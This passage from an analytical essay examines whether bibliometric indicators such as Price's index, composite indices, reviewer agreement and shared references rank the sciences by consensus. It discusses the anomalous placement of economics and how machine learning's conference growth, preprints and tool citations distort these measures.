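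Language models have not changed every field's wording equally, so they could alter the ranking of fields. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, compared trends in the abstracts of 638,937 preprints before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, the slope of the trend in hedging fell in artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology, and rose in medicine. Adoption also differs by field. According to infoDOCKET (2025), Kousha and Thelwall found that words associated with language models spread much more in science and engineering than in the social sciences and humanities. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 85% of biomedical papers from South Korea in 2025 showed signs of model assistance, compared with 28% from the United Kingdom, so a field's score may now depend on where its authors live.

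Evans and colleagues' samples end in 2011, so none of this affects their results. Analysts can still compare the wording of physics and sociology papers from before November 2022, but they can't do this for a field that has published most of its papers since then.

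## Do combined indices put the sciences in order?

Each indicator described so far is affected by something besides consensus. Growth raises Price's index, editors' policies change rejection rates, and language models alter the wording of abstracts. Some researchers therefore combine several indicators into a composite index, hoping that the distortions will cancel out and leave what the indicators have in common. This works only if the distortions are unrelated. If sociologists' habit of writing books makes their field look softer on five indicators, averaging the five will not remove that bias.

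### Building a composite index

Indicators come in different units, so an analyst first standardises them by subtracting the average across fields and dividing by the standard deviation. In the invented example below, graphs fill 8% of the page on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so physics, at 14%, scores (14 − 8) / 6 = +1. Shorter papers are supposed to indicate a harder field, so the analyst reverses the sign of the length scores. The standardised scores are in brackets.

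| Field | Graph area | Pages per paper | Reviewer agreement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 14% (+1.00) | 6 (+0.80) | 0.35 (+1.00) | +0.93 |
| Biology | 8% (0.00) | 9 (+0.32) | 0.25 (−1.00) | −0.23 |
| Sociology | 2% (−1.00) | 18 (−1.12) | 0.30 (0.00) | −0.71 |

The analyst then checks whether the indicators rise and fall together. Graph area and length correlate at 0.96, but reviewer agreement correlates at only 0.50 with area and 0.24 with length. Cronbach's alpha for all three is 0.80, above the usual threshold of 0.7, so the analyst averages each field's scores to get the index.

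This gives the traditional order, with biology closer to sociology than to physics. But the analyst might drop reviewer agreement because it fits the others badly. Alpha would then rise to 0.98, and biology would move closer to physics, with scores of +0.90, +0.16 and −1.06. The index would look more reliable because the analyst had removed the one indicator that disagreed with the hierarchy.

Standardising also hides how large the differences between fields are, because it gives the indicators the same spread in the index. Graphs take up seven times as much space in physics as in sociology, while reviewers agree to much the same extent in all three fields.

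### Simonton's five sciences

The best-known composite index is by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton. His *Psychology's status as a scientific discipline* (2004) combined seven indicators: the ratio of theories to laws, how much researchers consult colleagues, how fast knowledge becomes obsolete, the prominence of graphs, how early researchers make an impact, agreement in peer evaluations, and citation concentration. He then validated the index against five other measures: how often lecturers say "uh", "er" or "um", citation immediacy, how often other researchers anticipate a scientist's results, the age at which scientists receive the Nobel Prize, and rated hardness.

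The measures reflected a single dimension, with physics at the top, followed by chemistry, biology, psychology and sociology. Psychology was much closer to biology than to sociology. Simonton reports in *Select Publication Abstracts* that he replicated these findings with new measures in 2015. Simonton (2024) writes in *Phenomena complexity, disciplinary consensus, and experimental versus correlational research in psychological science* that in the later study, physics and chemistry form one close pair and biology and psychology another, with the widest gap between psychology and sociology.

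The correlations behind this order are high but imprecise. In the slides *Origins of Genius*, Simonton (2019) gives a median correlation of 0.92 between the indicators and the hierarchy, with a range from 0.64 for anticipated results to 0.99 for three indicators, including rated hardness. Across five fields, a correlation of 0.92 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.20 to 0.99. The Nobel Prize indicator can't cover all five fields, because there is no prize for psychology or sociology. Rated hardness mostly reflects the fields' reputations, so its correlation of 0.99 is weak evidence that the index measures consensus.

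Agreement in peer evaluations is the indicator with the median correlation of 0.92. Yet Cole's 1983 article, one of Simonton's sources, concluded that fields hardly differ in how far scientists agree about new work or about one another. Both can be right, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences. If five fields had agreement scores of 0.34, 0.33, 0.32, 0.31 and 0.30, the scores would correlate perfectly with the fields' ranks, even though the fields would have almost the same level of agreement.

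The seven indicators also came from separate studies, mostly published between the 1970s and the 1990s, each with its own sample of researchers or journals. Since each indicator gives a field one number, the index summarises at most 35 numbers. Researchers may have published an indicator only if it separated the fields. Fanelli and Glänzel found remarkably few null results in this literature and suspected publication bias. If so, an index made from the published indicators would exaggerate how well such indicators agree.

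Psychology's place next to biology is less certain than the overall order. Braught and colleagues' survey supports that placement, but in Fanelli's counts of positive results, psychology was further from biology than general social science was. As in the worked example, the position of a middle field can depend on which indicators an analyst includes.

### One sample for every indicator

Fanelli and Glänzel avoided the problem of mixing old studies by measuring every indicator on the same papers. They took 28,893 papers from 12 disciplines, all published at the start of 2012, with more than 1.1 million references between them. The main test compared four groups:

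- physical sciences: space science, physics and chemistry
- harder biology: molecular biology, and biology and biochemistry
- softer biology: plant and animal sciences, and environment and ecology
- social sciences: psychology and psychiatry, economics and business, and general social science

The table lists their indicators and what they expected of each in harder fields. The last column gives each indicator's strength in a regression that used all of them together, measured as the size of the estimated effect divided by its standard error, ignoring the sign.

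| Indicator | Expected in harder fields | Reason | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of references to books | Lower | Simpler questions need less space | 121 |
| Papers with which a paper shares references | Fewer | Research clusters around separate problems | 59 |
| Number of authors | More | Agreed aims let people divide the work | 43 |
| Diversity of sources cited | Lower | Important work appears in a few journals | 42 |
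| Number of pages | Fewer | Authors have less to justify | 42 |
| References shared with each of those papers | More | Papers on a problem use the same literature | 20 |
| Price's index | Higher | Researchers settle disputes faster | 14 |
| First-person pronouns | Fewer | Authors appeal less to their own authority | 12 (singular), 14 (plural) |
| Title words per page | More | Questions are more precisely defined | 8 |
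| Number of references | Fewer | Authors need less support for their claims | Wrong direction |

Before the regression, the researchers compared the four groups on each indicator. With three exceptions, which they considered minor, biology fell between the physical and social sciences, and harder biology came before softer biology. First, the average number of authors was highest in harder biology rather than physics, although the very largest teams followed the expected order. Second, use of "I" changed more abruptly between the natural and social sciences than a graded hierarchy predicts. Third, use of "we" made biology look more like the social sciences than any of the three views predicts.

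### Books matter far more than recent references

The regression estimates how well each indicator predicts a paper's group, from 1 for the physical sciences to 4 for the social sciences, when the other indicators stay the same. A difference of ten percentage points in the share of references to books corresponds to about a 1.9-fold difference in a paper's odds of belonging to a softer group. Ten points on Price's index change the odds by only 4%. When the researchers added mathematics at the hard end and the humanities at the soft end, the effect of Price's index fell to less than 1%.

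This is a poor result for a measure that many people had treated as the standard test of hardness. But in *A Bibliometric Test of the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, Fanelli and Glänzel also reported a pilot study of 1,200 papers in which Price's index was the second strongest predictor, after the share of references to books. The pilot calculated the index from references to journals only. The main study included books and dated them by their oldest edition, so papers that cite many books will tend to have a low index. Price's index may therefore add little once the regression accounts for the share of books.

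The number of references also gave an unexpected result. Papers in softer fields cite more works on average, as predicted, but in the regression a longer reference list indicated a *harder* field. This can happen when indicators overlap. If a typical physics paper has 30 references in 6 pages and a typical sociology paper has 50 in 20 pages, the sociology paper cites more works, but the physics paper cites twice as many per page. Among papers of equal length, a long list would therefore be a sign of physics. The researchers dropped the number of references as a predictor because it overlapped so much with the other indicators.

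Other indicators overlap too, so ten indicators don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence. Title words per page is largely another measure of article length, since a 12-word title scores 2 on a 6-page paper and 0.5 on a 24-page one. Its effect reversed in the extended test.

The regression also cannot show whether the sciences form a graded hierarchy or split at a single divide. As with graph area, an indicator that changed in a single step would still help to predict the groups' order. The evidence for a gradient comes from the comparison of averages, where biology lay in between.

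### Sharing many references with few papers

Fanelli and Glänzel considered shared references perhaps the most direct sign of consensus. In their coupling network, they counted how many other papers each paper was linked to and how many references each pair shared. They allowed for the length of reference lists and for the tendency of papers linked to the same third paper to be linked to each other.

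Papers in the physical sciences tended to share several references with each of a few other papers, whereas papers in the social sciences tended to share one or two with each of many. Biology was in between. For example, a paper on glaciers might share four references with each of three other glacier papers, while a sociology paper might share a single well-known book on social theory with forty papers on unrelated subjects. The researchers inferred that harder sciences are organised around well-defined problems, each with its own literature.

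As a result, the physical sciences' network had higher modularity, meaning that it divided more clearly into clusters. Shwed and Bearman took a *fall* in modularity as a sign of consensus, but they studied papers on a single disputed question, whereas the clusters within a whole science probably represent different topics. High modularity here is therefore good evidence of specialisation but only indirect evidence of agreement.

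The pattern was also less regular for single disciplines. Reference sharing was least coherent in psychology and psychiatry, not in general social science, which is hard to reconcile with Simonton's finding that psychology ranks close to biology. Plant and animal science looked less coherent than ecology, although ecologists study more complex systems. Fanelli and Glänzel suggest that some of these categories mix pure and applied research, which might explain the anomalies.

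### Consensus or habit?

Fanelli and Glänzel grouped papers by the journal categories of a commercial database, and whoever drew up those categories may have had the traditional hierarchy in mind. "Social sciences, general" could be a looser collection of journals than "space science", in which case its papers would share fewer references even if social scientists agreed just as much as space scientists. The researchers accept this as a possible limitation when comparing disciplines, but argue that it does not affect the broad groups, because the difference between studying human behaviour and studying non-living matter is objective.

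This reply supports the boundary between the groups, but the social sciences group still contains the loose category. The objection is therefore strongest against the results on shared references and much weaker against those on article length or number of authors, which do not depend on how many subjects a category covers.

Publishing habits are a more serious problem, because they could explain the strongest predictor. Social scientists may write books because complex subjects need more space, as the hierarchy implies, or because their disciplines have always done so. If a sociologist's university promotes people for writing books, her best work will be in a book, and colleagues will have to cite a book even if they all agree with it.

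Fanelli and Glänzel allow that culture influences these habits but think the subject matter limits its influence. They argue that no author controls how references are shared across a whole field, so the pattern can't be a matter of style. This is only partly convincing, because habits can produce collective patterns that nobody intends. When teachers assign the same classic text to every student, for example, a generation of papers then cites it.

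Their other argument is that many disciplines envy physics, so if publishing habits were arbitrary, one would expect sociologists and ecologists to have copied those of physicists by now. But a sociologist who wants to write four-page papers with twenty co-authors needs journals, referees and promotion committees that accept them, and envy alone would not change those institutions quickly.

The pronoun results support the authors better. Pronouns were the indicator they most expected to reflect convention, and also the one that best fitted the two-cultures view. If the other indicators were equally conventional, one would expect them to show the same sharp divide.

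### How strongly do the data favour a gradient?

The choice of indicators partly determined the result. Fanelli and Glänzel picked indicators that earlier researchers had either linked to consensus or found to separate the natural from the social sciences. *Science and its significant other* (2017) describes how Storer, Price and other early researchers began from a particular notion of what counts as scientific, and so from a hierarchy. The paper is mainly about the effect on the humanities, but the point also applies here. An indicator with this history will probably put physics ahead of sociology. Biology's position is the real test, because the indicator need not put it between the two.

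By a rough calculation, if there were no order, the four groups would fall in the predicted sequence by chance once in 24 times for each indicator. If the two-cultures view were right, the physical sciences and both halves of biology would be about level, and chance would put them in the predicted sequence one time in six. Suppose the overlapping indicators count as only three independent ones. All three would then show the predicted sequence by chance once in about 14,000 times if there were no order, and once in 216 times under the two-cultures view. If every indicator reflected a single shared habit, the chance under the two-cultures view would be one in six.

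The data therefore count heavily against the view that the sciences have no order, at least in how researchers write papers. They support a gradient more strongly than a single divide, but how much more strongly depends on how independent the indicators are. The gradient may not be steep. The main study was large enough to detect effects that explain only about 0.1% of the variation between papers, and the pilot found that many differences were very small. Its authors warned that variation within disciplines might challenge the conventional classifications.

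Higher consensus does not make physics a better science either. Ball (2013), in *Fuelling physics envy?*, accepts that the differences are real but objects to ranking fields by them. He argues that many questions in politics, ethics and the social sciences have no single answer, so a field that studies them may be better off with several competing views.

### Later tests

Simonton counts the 2013 study as a replication of his own work. It replicated the broad order from physical to social sciences, but it grouped psychology with the social sciences and so was not designed to test whether psychology is closer to biology.

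As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated Fanelli and Glänzel's full design on a new sample, although researchers have tested parts of it. Chi and Glänzel (2022), in *An article-based cross-disciplinary study of reference literature for indicator improvement*, looked for better ways to measure hardness from reference lists and concluded that a single indicator is not enough. They also observed a general shift towards citing more recent literature, whereas Zhang and Glänzel had found a shift towards older literature between 1992 and 2014.

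*Conceptual structure and the growth of scientific knowledge* (2022) counted the cores of closely connected concepts in each field's literature. The number of cores increased over time in every group of physical sciences and decreased in two of the three groups of social sciences, those around economics and psychology. This suggests that the physical and social sciences are moving apart, but the study did not test whether biology lies between them.

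A better check on any of these indices would be whether findings in the supposedly harder fields replicate more often, since replication shows more directly than page counts or reference lists whether data settle questions. Simonton cites little evidence on this, all from within psychology, and it fits poorly with the usual hierarchy. He associates the top of the hierarchy with experiments and the bottom with correlational research, which looks for relationships without manipulating anything. Yet the more correlational branches of psychology have higher replication rates than the more experimental ones.

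## Why does economics not fit the order?

The two best-known composite tests do not settle where economics ranks. Simonton did not include it among his five sciences, and Fanelli and Glänzel mostly averaged it with psychology and general social science. On single indicators, economics ranks anywhere from harder than physics to the softest field of all. The table lists results roughly from those that make economics look hardest to those that make it look softest.

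| Indicator | Source | Economics | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between members' lists of journals where they would like to publish | Van Buskirk and colleagues | 44% | Chemistry 35%, physics 32%, computer science 8% |
| Agreement between reviewers of the same NSF proposal | Cicchetti | 0.37 | Solid-state physics 0.32, chemical dynamics 0.25 |
| Stability of vocabulary | Evans and colleagues | 4th of 8 | Mathematics 3rd, biology 5th |
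| Coherence of shared references | Fanelli and Glänzel | Above psychology | Psychology lowest of the social sciences |
| Consensus as members rate it, 0–10 | Braught and colleagues | 7.42 | Physics 8.42, psychology 7.49, sociology 5.95 |
| Journals' rejection rate, 1967 | Zuckerman and Merton | 69% | Physics 24%, psychology 70%, sociology 78% |
| Turnover of vocabulary | Evans and colleagues | Below sociology | Chemistry highest |
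| Odds ratio for positive results, against space science | Fanelli | 5.07 | Physics 2.35, general social science 2.74, psychology 4.94 |

Some of the contradiction may come from how researchers define the field. Evans and Van Buskirk and their colleagues studied economics alone, while Fanelli used a database category that combines economics with business. Management and marketing papers often test a numbered list of hypotheses, and 47% of the papers in this category (55 papers) tested more than one.

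Fanelli's adjustment for multiple-hypothesis papers therefore has a large effect on economics and business. His model implies positive results in about 92% of the field's single-hypothesis papers and 83% of its multiple-hypothesis papers, or 88% overall. Without the adjustment, the field's odds ratio would be about 3.1, close to biochemistry's. More than a third of the multiple-hypothesis papers in his whole sample came from economics and business, so the size of the adjustment depends heavily on the field's own papers. Even at 3.1, economics would be among the softest third of his 20 disciplines, so the definition of the field explains only part of the anomaly.

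### A shared method

Economists may look united because they learn the same method. *The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2015) reports that economists widely agree on what PhD students should learn and rely on textbooks more than other social scientists do, even at graduate level. A 1990 survey found graduate training "amazingly similar" across departments.

Economists traditionally assume that people maximise something, such as income or satisfaction, and write the consequences as equations. Since the 1990s they have put more weight on research design, and especially on whether a study isolates the cause of an effect. One professor told Fourcade that if an economist's causality is "not identified", "that's the end of you".

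A shared method would explain several of the results that make economics look like a harder science. Evans and colleagues suggest that the growing influence of mathematical models may have kept the vocabulary of economics stable, since words such as "regression" and "equilibrium" can appear in papers on almost any economic subject. Reviewers who learned the same method should also agree more about proposals. The sociologist Michèle Lamont studied panels that award fellowships across disciplines and found that economists applied more uniform standards than most other panellists.

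This kind of agreement does not seem to require mathematics, because the historians on Lamont's panels judged work in their own field about as consistently as the economists did. Economists' methods have also changed. In five leading economics journals, citations to mathematics journals peaked in the mid-1970s and had almost disappeared by 2010–2012. The vocabulary measure would hardly register such a gradual change, because it compares each three-year period only with the one before.

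### Prestige and the top five journals

Economists also agree unusually closely about which departments and journals are best. Fourcade and her co-authors found that 40% of references in the *American Economic Review* were to the top 25 economics journals, while 22% of references in the *American Sociological Review* were to the top 25 sociology journals. They suggest that economists may have more consensus, or that the people at the top of the discipline may have more control over it. Each could also reinforce the other.

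There is good evidence that elite departments exert control in economics. A 2003 study by Han of hiring in seven disciplines found that departments almost always hire from departments of equal or higher prestige, and that this pattern was strongest in economics. If agreement about quality were enough to create such a hierarchy, mathematics should have one at least as steep, because mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. Elite departments also supplied 72% of the elected council members of the American Economic Association between 2010 and 2014, compared with 20% in the equivalent association for sociology and 12% in the one for political science.

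The hierarchy within economics is clearest in publishing. The "top five" journals are the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Review of Economic Studies*. Heckman and Moktan (2020), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, examined the careers of economists at the 35 leading US departments and found that articles in these journals strongly influence who gets tenure. They call the top five an unreliable filter because many influential papers appear elsewhere.

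Van Buskirk and colleagues found that researchers in every surveyed field except economics had published in more of their own five favourite venues than of their field's top five. In economics the difference was not significant, which suggests that economists' personal ambitions closely match the ranking that departments reward.

However, the top five journals do not all share one standard. In the 1990s, Harvard authors filled 13.4% of the pages of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which is based at Harvard, but only 4.5% of those of the *Journal of Political Economy*, which is based at Chicago. Chicago authors had about 9% of the pages in both. Fourcade and colleagues acknowledge innocent explanations, such as economists submitting more papers to their own university's journal, but note that the leading sociology journal based at Chicago has virtually no such bias.

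The top five journals are also a case where an indicator changed although consensus probably did not. Card and DellaVigna (2013) found in *Nine Facts about Top Journals in Economics* that the journals' combined acceptance rate fell from about 15% in 1980 to 6% in 2012. By Zuckerman and Merton's reasoning, this would mean that economists were losing their shared standards. But submissions had nearly doubled since 1990, and the journals were publishing fewer articles. Card and DellaVigna suspect they published fewer mainly because papers had become almost three times as long. Hargens found that changes in submissions hardly affect rejection rates, but a shortage of space does seem to matter here.

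Fanelli and Glänzel treat longer papers as a sign of a softer field and larger teams as a sign of a harder one. In these journals, the average article grew from 16 standardised pages in the early 1970s to 45.5 in 2011–2012, and the average number of authors rose from 1.3 to 2.2. Over those forty years, then, article length changed in the direction of a softer field while team size changed in the direction of a harder one.

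### What economists agree about

Polls are a more direct test of whether economists agree about the economy itself. Researchers have polled members of the American Economic Association about once a decade since 1976. *Consensus among economists 2020* (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez, 2021) analysed more than 1,400 responses to the latest poll, in which respondents could agree, agree with a proviso or disagree with each of 46 propositions.

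The researchers applied three tests of consensus to each proposition:

- The answers have low entropy, meaning that they are concentrated on one option. This is the same quantity that Evans and colleagues calculated for vocabulary.
- At least 67% of respondents are on one side, counting those with a proviso as agreeing.
- The answers differ significantly from an even three-way split.

Fifteen propositions passed all three tests, which the researchers call strong consensus. Fourteen passed two ("substantial") and 16 passed one ("moderate"). The "moderate" label is misleading, because with this many respondents almost any uneven split passes the third test. For example, the proposition that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers has "moderate" consensus, although 30% agreed, 35% agreed with a proviso and 35% disagreed.

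Economists agree most about trade. Only 5% disagreed that tariffs and import quotas usually reduce general economic welfare, and *Consensus Among Economists* (Fuller and Geide-Stevenson, 2003) had also found particularly strong agreement on free trade in a poll from 2000. Economists agree much less about macroeconomics, the study of whole economies. The one proposition that failed all three tests was that changes in total demand affect a country's output in the short run but not in the long run. Introductory textbooks commonly teach this, so it should belong to the core by Cole's definition, but the answers split almost exactly into thirds.

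Consensus seems to be growing. Of the 22 propositions that appeared in every poll since 1990, two had strong consensus in 1990 and seven in 2020. The larger sample can't explain this, because the first two tests depend only on percentages. But some of the new agreement is about values. The share of respondents who agreed without a proviso that income in the United States should be distributed more equally rose from 41% to 65%. Data alone cannot settle that question. Of the respondents who gave their politics, 47% called themselves liberal or very liberal and 11% conservative or very conservative. Earlier polls did not report political leanings, so it is hard to tell whether economists changed their minds or the association's membership changed.

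Agreement among economists also varies between countries. In *Consensus, dissensus, and ideology*, Amarante, Bucheli and Lara (2023) found less consensus among economists in Uruguay than elsewhere. Uruguayan economists may belong to more varied schools of thought, but the right answer to a question about trade or wages may also depend on the country. Physicists don't have this problem, because an electron has the same charge in every country.

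None of these polls can show whether economists agree more than physicists. The researchers mostly chose propositions from policy debates, and physicists might disagree just as much if asked about open questions in physics.

### Three kinds of consensus

Researchers can agree on method (how to do good work), on prestige (which journals, departments and people matter) or on findings (what is true). Economists agree strongly on prestige and fairly strongly on method, but their agreement on findings ranges from near-unanimity on tariffs to an even split on parts of macroeconomics.

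Much of the contradiction in the table disappears if the indicators measure different kinds of consensus. Surveys about journals measure agreement on prestige. Stable vocabulary probably reflects agreement on method, because economists use the same technical terms whatever they conclude. Reviewers' agreement mixes the two, since a reviewer may favour a proposal for its design or for its author's reputation. Shared references could reflect agreement on method, prestige or findings, since economists may cite the same paper for its technique, because it appeared in a top journal, or because they accept its result. Only the polls directly measure agreement on findings, and there are no comparable polls in physics.

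The share of positive results does not directly measure any of these kinds of agreement, but agreement on prestige could raise it. If tenure depends on publishing in five journals that reject 94% of submissions, and authors believe that editors prefer significant results, they have a strong incentive not to submit null results. Economics could then rank first for agreement about journals and, partly because of that agreement, last for hardness on Fanelli's measure.

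### Is economics simply harder?

Many economists would say there is no anomaly, and that their field is harder than the other social sciences. In a survey from the early 2000s, 77% of graduate students in elite economics programmes agreed that economics is the most scientific social science. The economist Richard Freeman wrote in 1999 that his colleagues believe sociologists and political scientists have weaker analytical tools and know less. He added that economics attracts students with higher test scores and teaches more demanding mathematics.

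Fourcade and colleagues reply that class, gender and race strongly influence test scores, and that people at the top of a hierarchy tend to see their position as a reward for merit. Test scores are also poor evidence of a field's hardness, because very able people can disagree indefinitely if no data can settle their dispute.

Edward Lazear's argument is better because it addresses complexity, the usual explanation for why social sciences are soft. He argued in 2000 that the formal language of economics lets economists "strip away complexity" and see what is essential. If so, they could reach consensus about a complicated subject by studying a simplified version of it. But they may then agree only about the simplified version. Many macroeconomic models represent a whole population by a single rational person. In the 2020 poll, 14% of respondents agreed without provisos that such models give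 generally useful and reasonably accurate predictions, and 43% disagreed.

The strongest evidence that economists settle questions with data may be a fall in consensus. In 1990, 63% of economists agreed without a proviso that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers, but by 2020 only 30% did. In between, researchers challenged the textbook view, most famously David Card and Alan Krueger, who found no job losses in New Jersey's fast-food restaurants after the state raised its minimum wage. If such studies changed economists' minds, the field revised an established belief in response to data, even on a politically charged question, as a hard science should. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez suspect that new research explains the largest shifts in opinion, but have not tested this. Now that the poll records political leanings, researchers could use future rounds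 to check whether liberal and conservative economists change their minds by similar amounts in response to new evidence.

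## What happens to the measures in machine learning?

Economics gets inconsistent scores because different indicators measure different kinds of agreement. Machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples, poses another problem because its publishing habits change what several indicators count. Researchers publish mostly at conferences, post papers online before peer review, and cite software and datasets as routinely as findings. The field's literature is also growing many times faster than those Price studied.

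### How fast the conferences are growing

The table shows the number of submissions to ICLR and NeurIPS. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), and the 2026 figures come from ICLR (2026) and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026).

| Conference | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 7,262 | 11,603 | 19,525 | about 60,000 |
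| NeurIPS | 15,671 | 21,575 | 30,709 | – |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect ICLR's 2027 submissions to pass 60,000. Hiemstra (2026) also puts the number at 60,000 and shared a social media post stating that ICLR received more submissions for 2027 than for all previous years combined. ICML, a third large conference, received about 26,600 submissions in 2026, according to *Rejoinder* (2026), a paper on ICML's reviewing.

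Growth like this should raise Price's index and, judging by Chu and Evans's results, citation concentration, even if researchers agree no more than before. It also makes the measures based on peer review harder to interpret. Between 2025 and 2026, ICLR's submissions rose by 68%, but its number of reviewers rose by only 18%. The NeurIPS experiments found steady agreement while each reviewer's workload stayed about the same. If agreement now falls at ICLR, overwork would be as good an explanation as a loss of consensus.

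Rejection rates are hard to define because many papers are withdrawn. ICLR accepted 5,357 papers in 2026, or 27% of submissions. But authors withdrew 5,042 papers, and the accepted papers were 39% of the 13,763 that received a decision, according to the conference's retrospective (ICLR, 2026). The rejection rate is therefore 73% or 61%. In Zuckerman and Merton's 1967 table, 73% would fall between psychology and sociology, and 61% between experimental psychology and economics. Either rate may reflect newcomers more than disagreement among established researchers. ICLR attributes much of the field's recent rise in submissions to papers with no author qualified to review. Such papers made up about 20% of its own submissions in 2026.

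### How old are the references?

*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) compared the average age of references in 20 fields, using papers from 1980 to 2023. Papers in natural language processing, the part of artificial intelligence that deals with text and speech, had the youngest references, at 9.4 years. Machine learning papers averaged 9.6 years, economics 10.4, physics 10.8, sociology 11.2 and history 14.9. Treating young references as a sign of a hard science would therefore rank natural language processing as harder than physics.

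Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, calculated a measure close to Price's index for about 71,500 language processing papers. They found that 62% of references were to work from the previous five years, which is within the range Price found for physics and biochemistry. The average age of the references was 6.0 years, compared with 9.4 in Wahle and colleagues' study. The two teams used different databases, and the difference between their figures is nearly twice the gap between language processing and sociology in Wahle and colleagues' ranking, so small differences in that ranking mean little.

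The trend over time is clearer. Nguyen and Eger examined about 300,000 arXiv papers in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024). Between 2013 and 2022, the average age of references fell from above 12 years to below 7 in four categories of AI research, while it rose from 10.3 to 13.7 years in particle physics. The average has since fallen further in some topics. In 2025 papers on reward models, which score the output of other models during training, references were 3.6 years old on average, according to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025).

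Some of this may come from incentives. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that reviewers rated a paper's empirical work as less novel if its references were older, so authors have a reason to cite recent papers whatever they think of them. Language models may have the opposite effect, since *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that they tend to cite older work than human authors do.

Researchers disagree about how much the field's growth contributes to its references being young. Nguyen and Eger think that young references are a natural result of a fast-moving field. Wahle and colleagues argue that growth is not the direct cause, because references still got younger after they divided the average age by the logarithm of the number of papers published that year. But growth makes references younger, so correcting for it should raise the average age in a growing field, and dividing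 by a number that rises with output lowers it.

### How much of the index is growth?

The formula from the section on Price's index gives a better test. Nguyen and Eger report that the median reference in arXiv's 2022 language processing papers was 3 years old. If the references follow the smooth curve that the formula assumes, the growth and ageing rates add up to (ln 2)/3 = 0.231, and Price's index is 1 − e^(−5 × 0.231) = 69%. The median in particle physics was 8 years, which gives a sum of 0.087 and an index of 35%.

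Submissions to the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where much of this work appears, rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, so the growth rate *g* is ln(3,378/664)/9 = 0.181. Particle physics papers on arXiv rose only from 4,642 to 5,174 over the same period, so *g* is 0.012. The fourth column shows the indexes that growth alone would have produced if researchers in both fields had cited papers without preferring old or new ones.

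| Field, 2022 | Price's index | Growth (*g*) | Index from growth alone | Ageing (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 69% | 0.181 | 60% | 0.050 |
| Particle physics | 35% | 0.012 | 6% | 0.075 |

So growth alone would produce most of the high index in language processing. If the field had grown as slowly as particle physics, its index would have been about 27%, below that of particle physics.

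These estimates are too rough to show that particle physics is the harder field. Nguyen and Eger report medians in whole or half years. A true median anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5 years would put the ageing rate in language processing between 2% and 10% a year, a range that includes the 7–8% for particle physics. The two fields are 34 points apart on the raw index, but the corrected figures show no clear difference between them.

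The raw index also put the two fields in the opposite order nine years earlier. In 2013, the median reference was 7.5 years old in language processing and 5.5 in particle physics, which implies indexes of about 37% and 47%. It is hard to believe that language processing went from softer than particle physics to much harder in nine years.

The result depends heavily on how one measures growth. The number of language processing papers on arXiv rose from 219 to 7,133 over the same period, so *g* would be 0.39 and growth alone would give an index of 86%, higher than the actual one. The ageing rate would then be negative, as if papers became more attractive with age. The likely reason is that researchers took up arXiv during these years. In 2015 the category received 587 papers, while Singh and colleagues counted 2,831 in the ACL's own archive. ArXiv counts may soon understate growth instead,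 because *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) reports that the site has decided to cap individual submissions. Conference submissions aren't ideal either, since researchers in this field also cite work in machine learning and linguistics, which grow at their own rates.

### Conferences, preprints and dates

Conferences raise Price's index because they publish faster than journals. Singh and colleagues found that, within language processing, references averaged 5.9 years old in conference papers and 7.2 in journal articles. They point out that journals usually take 6 to 18 months to publish an article.

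Preprints shorten the delay further. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. Among papers that reached 25 citations, the average time to do so fell from about 1,150 days to about 700. Li and colleagues think preprints and shared code were the main cause. If so, the drop would reflect a change in how researchers communicate, like the one preprints brought to physics.

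Preprints also give a paper more than one date. For example, Li and colleagues' list of the most-cited papers dates the paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a way of training programs to produce realistic images, to 2017, although it was presented in 2014. In a 2020 paper, a reference to it would count as recent by one date and old by the other. Databases may also list the preprint and the conference paper as separate works, which lowers citation concentration because it splits the counts of the most-cited papers. It can also hide shared references, because two authors who cite different versions of a paper will not appear to share that reference.

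Conference rules distort several indicators in Fanelli and Glänzel's composite test. ACL conferences long limited papers to eight pages, so a paper's length could not show how much the authors needed to explain. Organisers later allowed extra pages for references, and the average reference list grew by 42% between 2014 and 2021. Larger teams are supposed to indicate a harder field, and the average number of authors per paper at general AI conferences rose from 2.5 in 2000–2004 to 4.5 in 2020–2024. But one computer vision paper has 100 authors because it summarises a set of competitions and lists the people who took part.

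### Citing a tool

Li and colleagues measured citation concentration by ranking the papers in each area and estimating an exponent for how quickly citations fall with rank. The exponent was about 1.2 in machine learning and 0.9 in web search and information retrieval. (The paper prints 1,200 and 900, which must be thousandths.) At these exponents, the tenth-ranked paper would have 6% as many citations as the first in machine learning, and 13% in web search and information retrieval.

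The most-cited papers in machine learning include *PyTorch*, which describes a software library, and *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers who use a transformer cite the second paper, just as a biologist might name the maker of a microscope, even if they disagree completely about whether language models understand what they write. Such citations show agreement about tools, but they raise both concentration and the number of shared references, which by the usual reasoning would mean that machine learning researchers agree more about which work is important.

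A single tool can attract a large share of the citations in a small literature. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) covers the 1,066 papers from a Brazilian AI conference. One of them, which presents a language model for Portuguese, had 1,008 of their 6,904 citations, or 15%. Growth can also raise measured concentration, because a fast-growing field always has a large share of new papers, many of them uncited. In the same data, 128 of the 147 papers from 2025 (87%) had no citations by May 2026, compared with about 12% of papers at least three years old.

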